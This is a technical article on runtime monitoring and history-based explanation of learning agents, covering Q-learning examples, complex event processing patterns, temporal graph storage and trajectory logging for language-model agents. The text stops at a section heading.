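# Explaining learning agents from a record of their behaviour: runtime monitoring and history-based explanation

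## Learning agents, event streams and explanations

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and changes how it chooses them in response to the results. Some learning agents steer robots, some pick the advertisements on a web page, and some are language models that search documents and run other software. The people who build or supervise an agent often want to know why it did a particular thing. They could read the code of an ordinary program to find out, but a learning agent's code mostly contains the rule for learning. Its behaviour depends on numbers that the agent adjusts as it learns, and it may keep adjusting them after the decision they want to explain.

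Runtime monitoring means watching a program while it runs, usually with a second program. In history-based explanation, the monitor also records what the agent observed and did, and software uses that record to answer questions about the agent's behaviour. Researchers developed the approach around 2020 in work on software that reconfigures itself, and soon applied it to reinforcement learning.

### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses and learns

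Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step, the agent observes its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, describes the agent as seeking the policy that brings the most total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to prefer the shorter route.

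Reward is what the agent receives after one step. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's current estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value as the first practical pitfall. The distinction also matters in explanations, because an agent may accept a poor reward now when the action's Q-value is high, and an explanation that cites only the reward will make that action look foolish.

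The simplest agents keep their Q-values in a table with one cell for every pair of state and action. Q-learning, which the computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects one cell after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the state it ended up in. a′ is any action available in s′, so maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value available there, and γ is again the discount factor. The expression in square brackets is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference added to the old value. The arrow means that the updated value replaces the old one.

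Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction where turning left has a Q-value of 2 and turning right a Q-value of 3. It turns right, runs into a blocked corridor and receives a reward of −4. The best Q-value at its new position is 1. With γ = 0.9, the fresh estimate is −4 + 0.9 × 1 = −3.1, so the gap from the old value is −6.1. With α = 0.5, the Q-value of turning right changes by half that gap, from 3 to −0.05.

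When there are too many states for a table, a deep Q-network uses a neural network to predict the Q-values instead, so a single update can change the estimates for many states at once. Some methods don't use Q-values. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) explains that policy-based methods adjust the policy directly in response to reward, so a monitor has to log each action's probability instead of its Q-value.

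An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never find out that it had underrated another one. Exploration is taking an action other than the one the agent rates best, in order to learn about it. Agents commonly explore using the epsilon-greedy rule. With a small probability ε, the agent picks at random among all its actions, and otherwise it takes the top-rated one. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it takes the top-rated action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

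In a standard textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid that has a cliff along one edge. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls because of a random move, although its Q-values never favoured falling. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the update with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. It therefore accounts for the agent's random moves and settles on a longer path away from the edge.

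Language-model agents fit the same scheme. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the text so far can serve as the state, the next token (a word or part of one) as the action, and the model's predicted probabilities as the policy, which developers then tune with rewards for good output. Such an agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the agent uses tool calls to search and read a textbook.

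### The policy that acted may be gone

The robot turned right because its table rated right at 3, higher than any other choice. An update then overwrote that rating. When its supervisor asked about the turn an hour later, the table rated left at 2 and right at −0.05. From those values alone, the supervisor could wrongly conclude that the turn was exploration or perhaps a fault.

The central difficulty in explaining a learning agent is that its decisions depend on its past experience, and this difficulty grows the longer the agent runs. In reinforcement learning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the policy picks the actions, the actions determine what the agent experiences, and the experience changes the policy. Self-adaptive software had the same problem earlier. *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2020) reports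 that some systems had "compressed" their past until nobody could recover it, and users could no longer see what the decisions had been based on.

It is usually simpler to record the few numbers that produced each decision when it is made than to reconstruct them later. *Reinforcement Learning* treats the policy's parameters at any moment as the product of all the observations, actions and rewards up to then. Anyone who kept all of those, together with the starting values and any random numbers the learning used, could therefore rerun the learning and stop at the decision in question. This works for a small table, but it requires a complete record, and for a large network the rerun might take about as much computation as the original training. Saved copies of the policy help, but the nearest copy may be thousands of updates away from the decision.

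Language-model agents have a milder version of the problem. Their weights typically stay fixed during a task, but the text in their context keeps changing, and the surrounding software may trim or summarise it to save space. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time anyone asks for an explanation.

### Events, complex events and traces

In computing, "event" can mean either anything that happens or the object in a computer that records it. Luckham, Schulte and colleagues (2011) deliberately keep both senses in *Event Processing Glossary*. The second sense is the useful one for monitoring an agent, where an event is a time-stamped record of one thing that happened, such as one decision with its observation and reward.

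The glossary defines a complex event as one that summarises or represents a set of other events. The stock market crash of 1929, for example, represents many thousands of individual trades. In monitoring software, the term usually refers only to an event that the software creates when several simpler events match a stored pattern. If the robot turns back at the same junction three times within a minute, a monitor might create a single event to record this. Complex event processing (CEP) matches event streams against such patterns as the events arrive.

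Whether an event is simple or complex depends on who is observing it. A turn at a junction is a simple event to the robot's supervisor, but to the engineer who maintains the motors it may summarise hundreds of other events. An event can also be defined by something not happening, for instance when no reward arrives within a set interval. This is useful because many questions about agents concern what they failed to do.

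A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's observations, decisions and results. Researchers working on language-model agents usually call it a trajectory. In reinforcement learning, a trajectory is only the sequence of states, actions and rewards, which is not enough for explanation because it leaves out the Q-values. Two agents with quite different Q-values could produce the same trajectory, one by choosing the actions with the highest Q-values and the other by a run of random moves.

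The order of events also does not establish cause. Luckham and colleagues count event A as a cause of event B only if A had to happen for B to happen. If a door slams and the robot then turns right, the trace records both events in that order, but the door may have had nothing to do with the turn. For an epsilon-greedy agent, the selection rule provides part of the causal explanation in advance, because the Q-values for that state and the random draw together determine the action. Explaining why the agent had those Q-values requires tracing earlier events.

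### Kinds of explanation

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Parra Ullauri, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Aston University, takes that as its premise. Most research on explaining AI systems instead starts with the model as it is now, and sorts explanations in two ways.

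The first distinction is between intrinsic and post hoc explanations. An intrinsic explanation is built into the model. The usual example is a small decision tree, whose branches a person can follow from observation to action. A post hoc explanation is produced afterwards for a model that nobody can read directly, and is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) show in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that both kinds have drawbacks. One method for learning decision trees loses some performance when it converts its trainable tree into an ordinary readable one. An imitation can perform respectably, but the reader then understands the imitation rather than the original model. They also warn against plausible explanations that are not grounded in how the agent decided, because these raise people's trust without justification. Faithfulness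 is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the behaviour.

History-based explanations are post hoc, but they don't require a model that imitates the agent, because the monitor logged the values the agent was using. They can still go wrong if the monitor failed to log something relevant or if the question is badly formulated.

The second distinction is between local explanations, which account for one decision or a few, and global explanations, which account for the agent's behaviour as a whole. Parra Ullauri gives the example of a bank, where a customer who has been refused a loan wants to know about that refusal, while the developers want the logic behind every acceptance and refusal the system might produce. The distinction is a little less clear for agents, because their decisions come in sequences. Cheng and colleagues describe two methods that learn from stored traces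 which steps mattered most for the final reward. EDGE gives a global account of the policy, while AIRS, which they class as local, picks out the critical steps in a single trace that the user supplies.

Of the 49 papers that Milani and colleagues sorted, the closest to history-based explanation are those that trace an agent's behaviour to its training experience. They use the past to explain how the agent behaves now, whereas the robot's supervisor wants to know about a past action and the Q-values behind it. Tracing behaviour to training data has also worked poorly for language models so far. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were given more weight or removed, and Cheng and colleagues report that several groups found they performed poorly at that scale. One suspected reason is that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing.

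### Where the approach came from

Event processing is the oldest of the three sources. David Luckham's group at Stanford University and a team at the company TRW developed Rapide, a language for simulating hardware and software as streams of events. *The Stanford Rapide Project* dates the work from 1989 to 2000, with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Luckham (2022), in *The Origins of Complex Event Processing*, recalls that Rapide tracked which events caused which and let an engineer define a high-level event as a pattern of many lower-level ones. An Add instruction in a chip, for example, may involve about 20 transfers between registers and several hundred logic-gate operations. A wrong connection among the gates is easy to miss, but at the instruction level it appeared as a failed Add.

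At some point the group separated the analysis tools from the simulator and applied them to any system that generated events, either live or after the fact. To get the full benefit, the user needed a model of which events in that system cause which, and this is still true for learning agents. The tools could handle several hundred events a minute. Parra Ullauri notes that by 2022 commercial engines were handling up to millions a second.

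The idea of checking a program while it runs comes from runtime verification, in which a monitor observes the program and determines whether it satisfies or violates a written specification. Parra Ullauri distinguishes online monitoring, which does this during the run, from offline monitoring, which stores traces for analysis afterwards. Monitoring for explanation can use much the same techniques, but "why" questions generally come after the specification is written and may concern something that nobody thought to specify.

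The third source is self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration as conditions change. One example from Parra-Ullauri and colleagues is a data-backup network that switches between an energy-saving layout and a more reliable one. Designers commonly split such a system into a part that does the work and a part that manages it, and IBM proposed a loop for the managing part that became the standard description:

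- Monitor: collect and filter readings from the system and its surroundings.
- Analyse: work out whether the system needs to change.
- Plan: choose the best option and draw up the steps.
- Execute: carry them out.

All four steps share a store of knowledge, which is the K in MAPE-K. This knowledge is often a runtime model, an abstract description of the system that software updates as the system runs. The link can work in both directions, so that changing the model also changes the system.

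An ordinary runtime model describes only the current state, so it has the same weakness as the robot's table. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues proposed also keeping the model's past versions in a temporal graph database, which stores linked objects and preserves every earlier version of each object and link. This was workable for the backup network, but reinforcement learning produces far more data, and storing all of it can take too much disk space and time. Parra Ullauri's thesis therefore puts a CEP engine in front of the database to select which moments to keep. The combined design is called ETeMoX (Event-driven Temporal Models for Explanations). It predates the wide use of language-model agents and was intended for developers and domain experts, who could be expected to know what a Q-value is.

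## Choosing the questions and recording the data that answer them

Software can build an explanation only from data that the monitor kept, so the people who set up the monitor have to think about what questions will be asked before the agent starts work. Those questions depend on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. Parra Ullauri compares explanation methods by whether they help people to justify, discover, control and improve.

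People who ask about the same event may need different data. Suppose a delivery robot takes the long way round and a parcel arrives late. The customer wants a justification, meaning a good reason for that one trip. The building manager wants control, and needs to hear of the problem in time to reroute the robot. A planner may hope to discover something nobody had noticed, such as that the short corridor fills with people after lunch. The developer wants to improve the robot and is looking for a flaw that affects many trips.

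| Question | Usual purpose | Data the monitor has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent take this action? | Justify | The observation, the available actions, the Q-value or probability of each at that moment, and the action taken |
| Was it exploring? | Justify, improve | The same data, plus the exploration rate and whether the agent picked at random |
| Why did it rate that action so highly? | Justify, improve | Every earlier change to that Q-value, with the reward behind it and the learning rate |
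| Why did it do something that made matters worse? | Justify | The results over many later steps |
| Is it getting better at the task? | Discover, improve | The reward at regular intervals over the whole run |
| Do two agents get in each other's way? | Discover | Both agents' decisions and positions, on a shared clock |
| Is it about to do something it should not? | Control | Live events, and the limits or permissions in force |
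| What happened after someone changed a setting? | Control | The old and new settings, the time, the person, and the results before and after |

Answering a question about one action takes every detail of a single step, while a question about a trend takes only a few details from many steps, and a sample of those steps is often enough. Since nobody can foresee every question, it is safest to have the agent publish each decision in full and to use a filter afterwards to limit how much is kept.

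### Four levels of use

In 2020, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues set out a roadmap for adding history to a self-adaptive system in stages. Each stage needs the components of the earlier ones.

- Level 1, analysis after the run: the system writes a log that software can parse, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Once it has finished or crashed, an importer turns the log into a temporal graph, and people query the graph.
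- Level 2, live explanation: the importer adds each new state while the system runs, so people can ask about its past without stopping it.
- Level 3, human steering: a person or another program can change the running system through effectors, which are controls for its priorities, settings or actions. The monitor records these interventions too.
- Level 4, a system that uses its own history: it might spot a slow decline that no single moment reveals, or look up how its decisions in similar situations turned out.

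Parra Ullauri's thesis implements the first three levels and leaves the fourth for later. Some language-model agents now implement a version of the fourth. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) describes methods that extract lessons from an agent's past trajectories and use them to guide later tasks. This makes recording harder, because the history now helps cause the agent's behaviour. To explain such an agent's decision, the monitor also has to log which lessons were available to the agent when it made the decision.

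Explaining a system while it runs slows it down. In the 2020 test, the data-backup network paused after each simulated step until the graph was up to date. After every step, the researchers also ran a query for choices that had lowered reliability at first and raised it later, and it found 29 in 2,000 steps. In one case, the network chose its energy-saving layout, and the estimated probability that it was meeting its reliability goal fell from 0.852 to 0.841. Two steps later, the probability had risen to 0.943. An operator who saw only the fall might have overruled a sound decision.

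| Version of the monitor | Steps | Minutes without it | Minutes with it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 1,000 | 18.25 | 94.65 | 419% |
| 2020, searching the whole history each time | 2,000 | 37.49 | 43.54 | 16% |
| 2020, jumping to moments marked in advance | 2,000 | 37.49 | 38.36 | 2.3% |

The earlier version converted each logged state into a second file for the database software to load, and it started new processes to request the updates. The 2020 version still wrote a log file at each step but dropped the second file and the extra processes. Updating the graph then took only about 1.4% of the running time. Searching it took longer, because each query went through the entire history, which kept growing. The setup in the last row of the table avoids this by having the database mark situations of interest as they happen, so that a query can go straight to them.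 This cut the median query time on the server from 162 milliseconds to 12, but it works only for questions that someone thought of before the run.

The 2.3% overhead also depends on how slow the system was. One simulated step took about 1.1 seconds, and the monitor added roughly 26 milliseconds. An agent that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds would run at less than a third of its normal speed if it had to wait that long each time. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues planned to run the monitor alongside the system without making it wait, which would leave the graph slightly behind.

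### A robot with two corridors

A small example can show what the recording has to capture. A delivery robot makes the same trip again and again, and each time it chooses corridor A or corridor B. There is only one state, the entrance where the corridors divide. The trip ends when the robot comes out at the other end, so no later reward enters the calculation. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-learning update then becomes

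Q ← Q + 0.5 (r − Q)

which moves the Q-value of the chosen corridor halfway towards the reward r. The Q-values in this table are the ones the robot held just before it chose.

| Step | Q of A | Q of B | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | A | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | A | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | A | 8 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 6 | A | 8 |
| 8 | 7.25 | 6 | A | 8 |

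The supervisor asks why the robot took corridor B at step 4. It did so because of a bad trip through corridor A at step 3. The robot had rated A at 8 until then, but the trip earned a reward of only 2, and the update lowered the rating to 8 + 0.5 × (2 − 8) = 5. The robot rated B at 6 at step 4, so B was its best choice. Any reward below 4 on the trip would have put A's rating below B's.

Now suppose the supervisor has only the robot's present policy. After step 8 the Q-value of A is 7.25 + 0.5 × (8 − 7.25) = 7.625, and that of B is still 6. Judged by these values, the choices of B at steps 4 and 5 wrongly look like exploration. The choice of A at step 6 looks routine, but the robot was exploring, because it rated B higher at the time. The supervisor would therefore misread three of the eight steps.

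Even the full table doesn't show why the trip at step 3 went badly. For that, the monitor would need an observation from inside the corridor, such as a crowd or a closed door. The table also doesn't prove that the robot chose B at step 4 because of its Q-value, since an epsilon-greedy agent sometimes draws at random and lands on its top-rated action. With two corridors and ε = 0.1, random draws account for about 5% of the times it takes that action. One extra field recording whether the agent drew at random would distinguish the two cases.

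### From the agent to the trace

In the design that Parra Ullauri describes, developers add one task to the agent, publishing a log message at each step. The message goes to a broker, a program that receives messages under named topics and forwards them to any program that has subscribed. Because the agent doesn't need any information about the subscribers, developers can replace the monitor or move it to another computer without changing the agent's decision-making code.

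The agent has to copy its Q-values into the message before it learns from the reward. If it copies them afterwards, the entry for step 3 will show A at 5 and B at 6 with A chosen, so an ordinary decision will look like exploration. The entry for step 6 will show A at 6.5, which hides the exploration that happened there. Each message also needs its step number, because without it nobody can tell whether the robot stood still or the monitor missed some messages.

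A translator subscribes to the topic and parses each message. The robot's code might list its options as 0 and 1 and its ratings as a pair of unlabelled numbers. The translator must interpret 0 as corridor A and the first number as that corridor's Q-value. It passes the result on as an event, which a filter (the subject of the next section) may then discard.

Events that pass the filter must fit a trace schema, which defines the types of record and the links between them. Parra Ullauri's core schema has one log entry for each time step. The entry contains an identifier, the agents, their available actions, their observations and their decisions. Every decision must link to exactly one agent, one observation and one chosen action, and every measurement in an observation must link to the quantity it measures. An extension for reinforcement learning adds the state before the action, the Q-value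 of each available action, and the reward.

With these links, a query for any question about a decision can start from the decision itself. To find out what else the robot could have done at step 4, the query follows that decision's links to the two Q-values. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues split the schema in this way so that its general part would suit systems that don't use reinforcement learning. The backup network's entries contain goals, an estimated probability of meeting each one, and a table of rewards instead of a Q-table, but its decisions and observations have the same form as the robot's.

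### Storing only what changed

A temporal graph database can save space by using copy-on-write, which writes a new version of an object only when that object changes. The simplest way to keep the past, saving a full copy of everything at every step, wastes space when little has changed. Parra Ullauri illustrates the difference with a small social network that at first holds Eve, Bob and a video that Bob owns. Eve then watches the video, and the database writes a new version of Eve. Next, Alice joins and sends Bob a friend request, and the database writes one record for Alice. It has now stored five records, where three full copies would have needed ten. To show Bob at the final step, the database looks up his most recent version, which is still the original.

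For the corridor robot, a copy-on-write database would hold five versions of A's Q-value (8, 5, 6.5, 7.25 and 7.625) and one of B's, whereas full copies at the start and after each of the eight steps would hold eighteen numbers. Copy-on-write saves much less with a deep Q-network, where one update can change many Q-values. Each decision is also a new object, so the history grows even when the Q-values don't change.

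Times can also be stored in the graph itself. In *Towards Highly Scalable Runtime Models with History* (2020), Sakizloglou, Ghahremani and colleagues give every element a creation time and a deletion time. When a patient's sensor and a drug pump are connected at time 1 and separated at time 3, the software keeps the connection in the graph and records 3 as its deletion time. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (Sakizloglou, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2020) adds a way to save memory. Before the run, the software analyses the stored queries and works out how long each element could still affect an answer. It can then delete elements that have left the system once that time has passed. This suits a hospital that has to check whether sepsis patients receive antibiotics within an hour of triage, but it is poorly suited to open-ended "why" questions because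 the software deletes whatever the stored queries don't need.

Other formats may be good enough, depending on the questions. A plain text log is the easiest to produce, and most programs already write one. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues object that developers usually write logs for people to read, with little support for automated processing beyond simple filters and tags. A time series, a sequence of measurements in time order, works well for numbers. It would be enough for the corridor robot, which needs only four short series. Time series become awkward when the set of things being recorded changes, for instance when a third corridor opens or a second robot joins and the supervisor wants to know which robot was using which corridor.

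A provenance graph records where each piece of data came from. For every change, it stores who or what made it, the activity under way and the object affected. For step 4, it could link the value of 5 directly to the update that produced it and to the reward of 2 behind that update. In a temporal graph, the supervisor would look up both Q-values at step 4, then go back one version to see when A fell. A provenance graph is therefore more convenient for tracing where a value came from, while a temporal graph is more convenient for seeing the whole system at a given time. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues add that their own method can reuse logs that a system already writes, while the provenance method they compare it with connects easily only to systems that already keep a runtime model.

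### Recording a language-model agent

A language-model agent's next action depends on the model and on the text in its context, so the monitor has to record both instead of copying a Q-table. For Zheng and Yang, a trajectory includes the messages sent to the model, its responses, its tool calls and their results. They also want the run's settings, namely the exact model, the available tools and their versions, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the random seed.

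Developers can collect this data from inside the agent's software or at its edges. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and finds that most logging tools work from the inside, through hooks in the framework that runs the agent. These tools can link a tool call to its task and the step within it. Tools at the edges intercept network traffic or requests to the operating system. They can catch effects that the framework doesn't report, but they then have to match those effects to the agent and task that caused them. Only a few tools combine the two approaches.

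Researchers have also adapted provenance graphs to these agents. The software in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) stores each model call as an activity that used a prompt and generated a response, and links it to the tool execution in which it took place. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the same web standard, W3C PROV, so that a user can trace a final output back through responses, prompts and input data. Such a link shows that the model received a certain text, but not whether the text affected the response.

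Zheng and Yang say that existing stores handle trajectories badly, partly because they lose the structure. A session contains turns, which contain steps, which contain messages, and one agent may start others that work at the same time. Research teams commonly write all this to text files and process them with scripts made for one task. Commercial log stores treat each event separately, so a developer has to write code to reconstruct what was in the model's context at a given step. The software may also fail to detect when a session has ended, because hours or days can pass between requests.

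Another difficulty is repetition, because each request to the model normally contains the whole conversation so far. When Zheng and Yang compressed data from a service that they run, it shrank to a twentieth of its size. Copy-on-write, where the store adds only the newest messages each time, works less well when agents change the earlier part of their context, which they often do by cutting long tool results or replacing old messages with a summary. Zheng and Yang put the share of sessions that do this at 80%, but their own sample suggests a lower share. Of 5,951 sessions, 3,794 never split into diverging versions. The other 2,157, or 36%, split so often that they made up more than 80% of all the versions to store.

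An agent may break a rule because the message containing it disappeared when the software shortened the context by summarising it. Someone who reads the full conversation afterwards will find the rule and conclude that the agent ignored it. As in the corridor example, the mistake is to explain the agent's behaviour from a present record instead of the one it acted on. The monitor therefore has to keep both the original messages and the shortened context that the model received.

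TrajectoryDB is a proposed database that would store trajectories with their structure, their repeated text and the links between a later judgement and its evidence. Zheng and Yang present it as a vision, and most of their paper consists of open design questions.

### Gaps in the record

Logs probably omit the alternatives to the chosen action more often than anything else. A log of only the robot's actions and rewards would show B at step 4 and a reward of 6, but not that A was also an option. For language-model agents, a monitor can list the available tools. It is harder to record how likely the model was to call each one, because a tool call consists of many tokens and the probability of each token depends on the ones before it. A developer could instead run the same model on the same context many times and count how often it makes each call, if the monitor recorded the model, the context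 and the sampling settings exactly.

Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to logging and find that they commonly record inputs and results but less often record reasoning and permissions. They conclude that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that the monitor omitted during the run. Some tools still try to recover it, such as Watson, which reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may be useful, but anyone who stores it in the trace should label it as a guess so that readers don't mistake it for something the agent produced.

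An otherwise good trace can be unusable if nobody recorded which model and which version of the framework produced it. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 runs by coding agents on a standard set of software problems. They had to exclude submissions when they couldn't establish the model and framework version, which the agents' developers knew at the time and could have saved in a few lines. They also excluded submissions that contained only the final change to the code, since these had no trace to study.

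Recorded data must also be translated from each system's own format. Parra Ullauri wrote a separate translator by hand for each system he studied, and he notes that this requires expertise that ordinary users may lack. The problem has grown with the number of agent frameworks. Ma and colleagues found no common format across 43 frameworks and needed 45 parsers. Shared standards are beginning to help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that companies have started to adopt the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, which now cover language models and agents. *AgentTrace* (2026) records every event with an identifier, a precise time and its task, and stores it both as a line of text and in OpenTelemetry's format. A language model can also translate the data while the agent runs. In a prototype by Wang and colleagues, this handled format changes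 better than fixed rules did, but it succeeded less often as the events became more varied.

Data translated into a common format can still mean different things in different frameworks. Ma and colleagues compared how often each agent's actions produced errors with how often it solved the problem. Runs with fewer errors were more successful in 47 combinations of model and framework but less successful in 48 others, perhaps because some frameworks have the agent test and repair its work until it passes. An explanation that cites an error rate therefore has to take account of the framework it came from.

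## Selecting what to keep with event patterns

In ETeMoX, the CEP engine sends the database only the events that match its patterns. This saves disk space and query time, but the other events are permanently lost.

### How a CEP engine works

ETeMoX uses an engine called Esper, which stores queries, or patterns, in memory and runs events through them. Esper's developers compare it to a database turned upside-down, because a conventional database stores data and runs queries on it. When an event arrives, Esper checks it against the patterns, reports any match and drops the event unless it is still needed to evaluate a pattern.

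The simplest pattern is a filter, a condition on a single event, such as a reward below 3. The engine doesn't have to store anything to apply it. According to EsperTech, the company behind Esper, the engine first discards events that no pattern can use, so no pattern has to process them.

A sequence is a pattern of several events in order, such as a door closing and then the robot turning back. Each time a door closes, the engine starts a partial match and holds it in memory until the robot turns back. If a door closes twice before the robot turns back, the engine reports two matches, one for each closing, as EsperTech shows with a similar example. A developer who wants a single match has to add the condition that no other door closes in between.

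Partial matches can also accumulate. Suppose a pattern matches a decision followed by its reward, and the network loses 1,000 reward messages. The engine will hold 1,000 partial matches indefinitely, unless the pattern has a time limit that ends each one after, for example, ten seconds. A time limit also lets a pattern match when an expected reward fails to arrive.

A window holds the last few events, or the events of the last few seconds, so that the engine can compute totals and averages over them. With a window of three trips, the corridor robot's total reward after step 3 is 8 + 6 + 2 = 16. At step 4, the engine adds the new reward of 6 and subtracts the oldest reward of 8, which gives 14. If several robots share the corridors, the developer can group the events by robot. The engine then keeps a separate window and separate partial matches for each robot, so that it doesn't match one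 robot's closed door with another robot's turn.

When a pattern matches, it creates a new event that other patterns can use. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo (2021), in *From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability*, stacked patterns in this way to describe simulated drones that were learning where to fly. One layer labelled each decision as exploration or exploitation (taking the top-rated action). A second layer compared successive labels to count how often the drones switched between the two. Other patterns counted how often the reward then rose, fell or stayed the same. A small diagram showed these counts for the whole run, which made it a global explanation of the drones' behaviour.

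Sequence patterns depend on events arriving in the order in which they happened, which networks don't guarantee. If the message for step 3 takes longer than the one for step 4, a pattern that should match the two in order may miss them or match the wrong pair. The usual remedy is to hold events briefly and release them in timestamp order, and EsperTech's Esper includes a time-order window for this. A two-second delay handles events up to two seconds late, but it also delays every alert by two seconds. Events that arrive even later should probably still be stored for explanation and marked as late, since their step numbers show where they belong. Alarms are harder to correct, because a pattern that matches on a missing reward may fire just before the reward arrives, and the developer then needs another pattern to cancel the alarm.

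### A pattern for exploration

Parra-Ullauri and colleagues wrote their exploration pattern for drones with five possible moves. Cut down to the robot's two corridors, it looks like this:

```
insert into Exploration
select d
from pattern [every d = Decision]
where max(d.qA, d.qB) != d.qChosen
  and max(d.qA, d.qB) != 0
```

- `insert into Exploration` names the new event that each match creates.
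- `select d` copies the matching decision into that event, with all its fields.
- `from pattern [every d = Decision]` takes each decision as it arrives and calls it d. Without the word "every", the engine would match the first decision and then stop.
- `where max(d.qA, d.qB) != d.qChosen` requires the higher of the two Q-values to differ from the Q-value of the chosen corridor (`!=` means "is not equal to").
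- `and max(d.qA, d.qB) != 0` leaves out decisions where the highest Q-value is exactly 0.

On the eight trips in the corridor example, the pattern matches steps 2 and 6, which is correct as far as we can tell from the Q-values.

The last line was probably meant to skip states the agent knows nothing about, where every Q-value is still at its initial 0. The line before it already skips these states, because no action in them has a lower value than any other. The last line therefore removes only decisions where the best Q-value is 0 and the agent took an action with a negative Q-value. These decisions are real exploration, and they may be common early in training if the agent often receives penalties.

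A larger gap comes from random draws that land on the top-rated action, since these look like ordinary decisions. If an epsilon-greedy agent draws evenly among n actions with probability ε, the pattern matches only this share of all its decisions:

ε × (1 − 1/n)

With ε = 0.1 and two corridors, the pattern matches 5% of decisions, so it misses half of the random draws. With five actions it matches 8%, and with 100 it matches 9.9%. A developer who knows the number of actions, n, can correct the total by dividing by (1 − 1/n), which turns 8% back into 10%. This corrects only the total and can't identify which of the ordinary-looking decisions were random.

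Parra-Ullauri and colleagues counted 9.01% of 40,000 decisions as exploration, and took this to confirm the drones' 90% exploitation setting. If exploring drones chose evenly among their five moves, the expected figure was 8%. Over that many decisions, chance would rarely shift it by more than 0.3 percentage points. The drones may have followed a slightly different rule, or an error such as logging Q-values after the update may have added false matches.

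Ties widen the gap. If k of the n actions share the top rating, the pattern matches a share ε × (1 − k/n) of the choices, which is 6% when ε is 10% and two of five moves are tied. When all the Q-values are equal, as they often are at the start of training, the pattern matches nothing, although every choice is arbitrary. Near-ties cause the opposite problem. If the robot rates A at 6.000 and B at 5.999, a random draw of B counts as exploration, but the supervisor learns almost nothing from it about the robot's preferences.

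The pattern also assumes that the agent normally takes its top-rated action. Some agents instead choose every action at random, with higher-rated actions more likely. Language models usually pick their tokens this way. A lower-rated choice is ordinary behaviour for these agents, so the monitor should not label it as exploration. For epsilon-greedy agents, the extra field for random draws solves the earlier problems, but not this one.

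### Keeping everything, a sample or only the matches

The simplest ways to reduce a history are to keep every nth step or to keep only the steps that match a pattern. Either can lose the explanation of a decision. Here is what the supervisor could learn about the robot's choice of corridor B at step 4:

| Policy | Steps kept | What the record shows about step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 to 8 | A's rating fell from 8 to 5 after a reward of 2 at step 3, which left B on top |
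| Every fourth step | 4 and 8 | B had the higher rating, but not why |
| Exploration only | 2 and 6 | Not the decision itself, only that A's rating fell from 8 to 5 at some point between steps 2 and 6 |

The supervisor can't work out the missing trip from what is left. A fall in the rating from 8 to 5 could come from one trip with a reward of 2, or from two trips with a reward of 4 each, since the first would lower the rating to 6 and the second to 5.

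Sampling works well for slow trends. In ETeMoX's tests on simulated drones, average rewards from every tenth step were close to those from the full history. Sampling works badly for rare events, because taking every tenth step keeps only about one in ten of them. It can also give a skewed record when events follow a regular rhythm. If two robots take turns publishing events, keeping every fourth event keeps only one robot's decisions. Grouping events by robot before sampling avoids this.

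Keeping only the matches preserves every case of interest but leaves nothing to compare them with. For example, a store of 3,605 exploration steps isn't enough to calculate the exploration rate without the total number of decisions. The engine can count all decisions with little computation before discarding those that don't match. The matches are also a biased sample for other purposes, such as estimating average reward. The corridor robot's average reward is 7 over its two exploration steps and 6.5 over all eight steps.

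A pattern designed for the question does better, such as one that matches two successive decisions when the top-rated corridor changes from the first to the second, and stores both. This keeps steps 3, 4, 6 and 7, which are half the data, and fully explains the choice at step 4. It would be less useful if several mildly bad trips had lowered A's rating in stages, because it would store only the last of them.

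### When rising rewards count as stable

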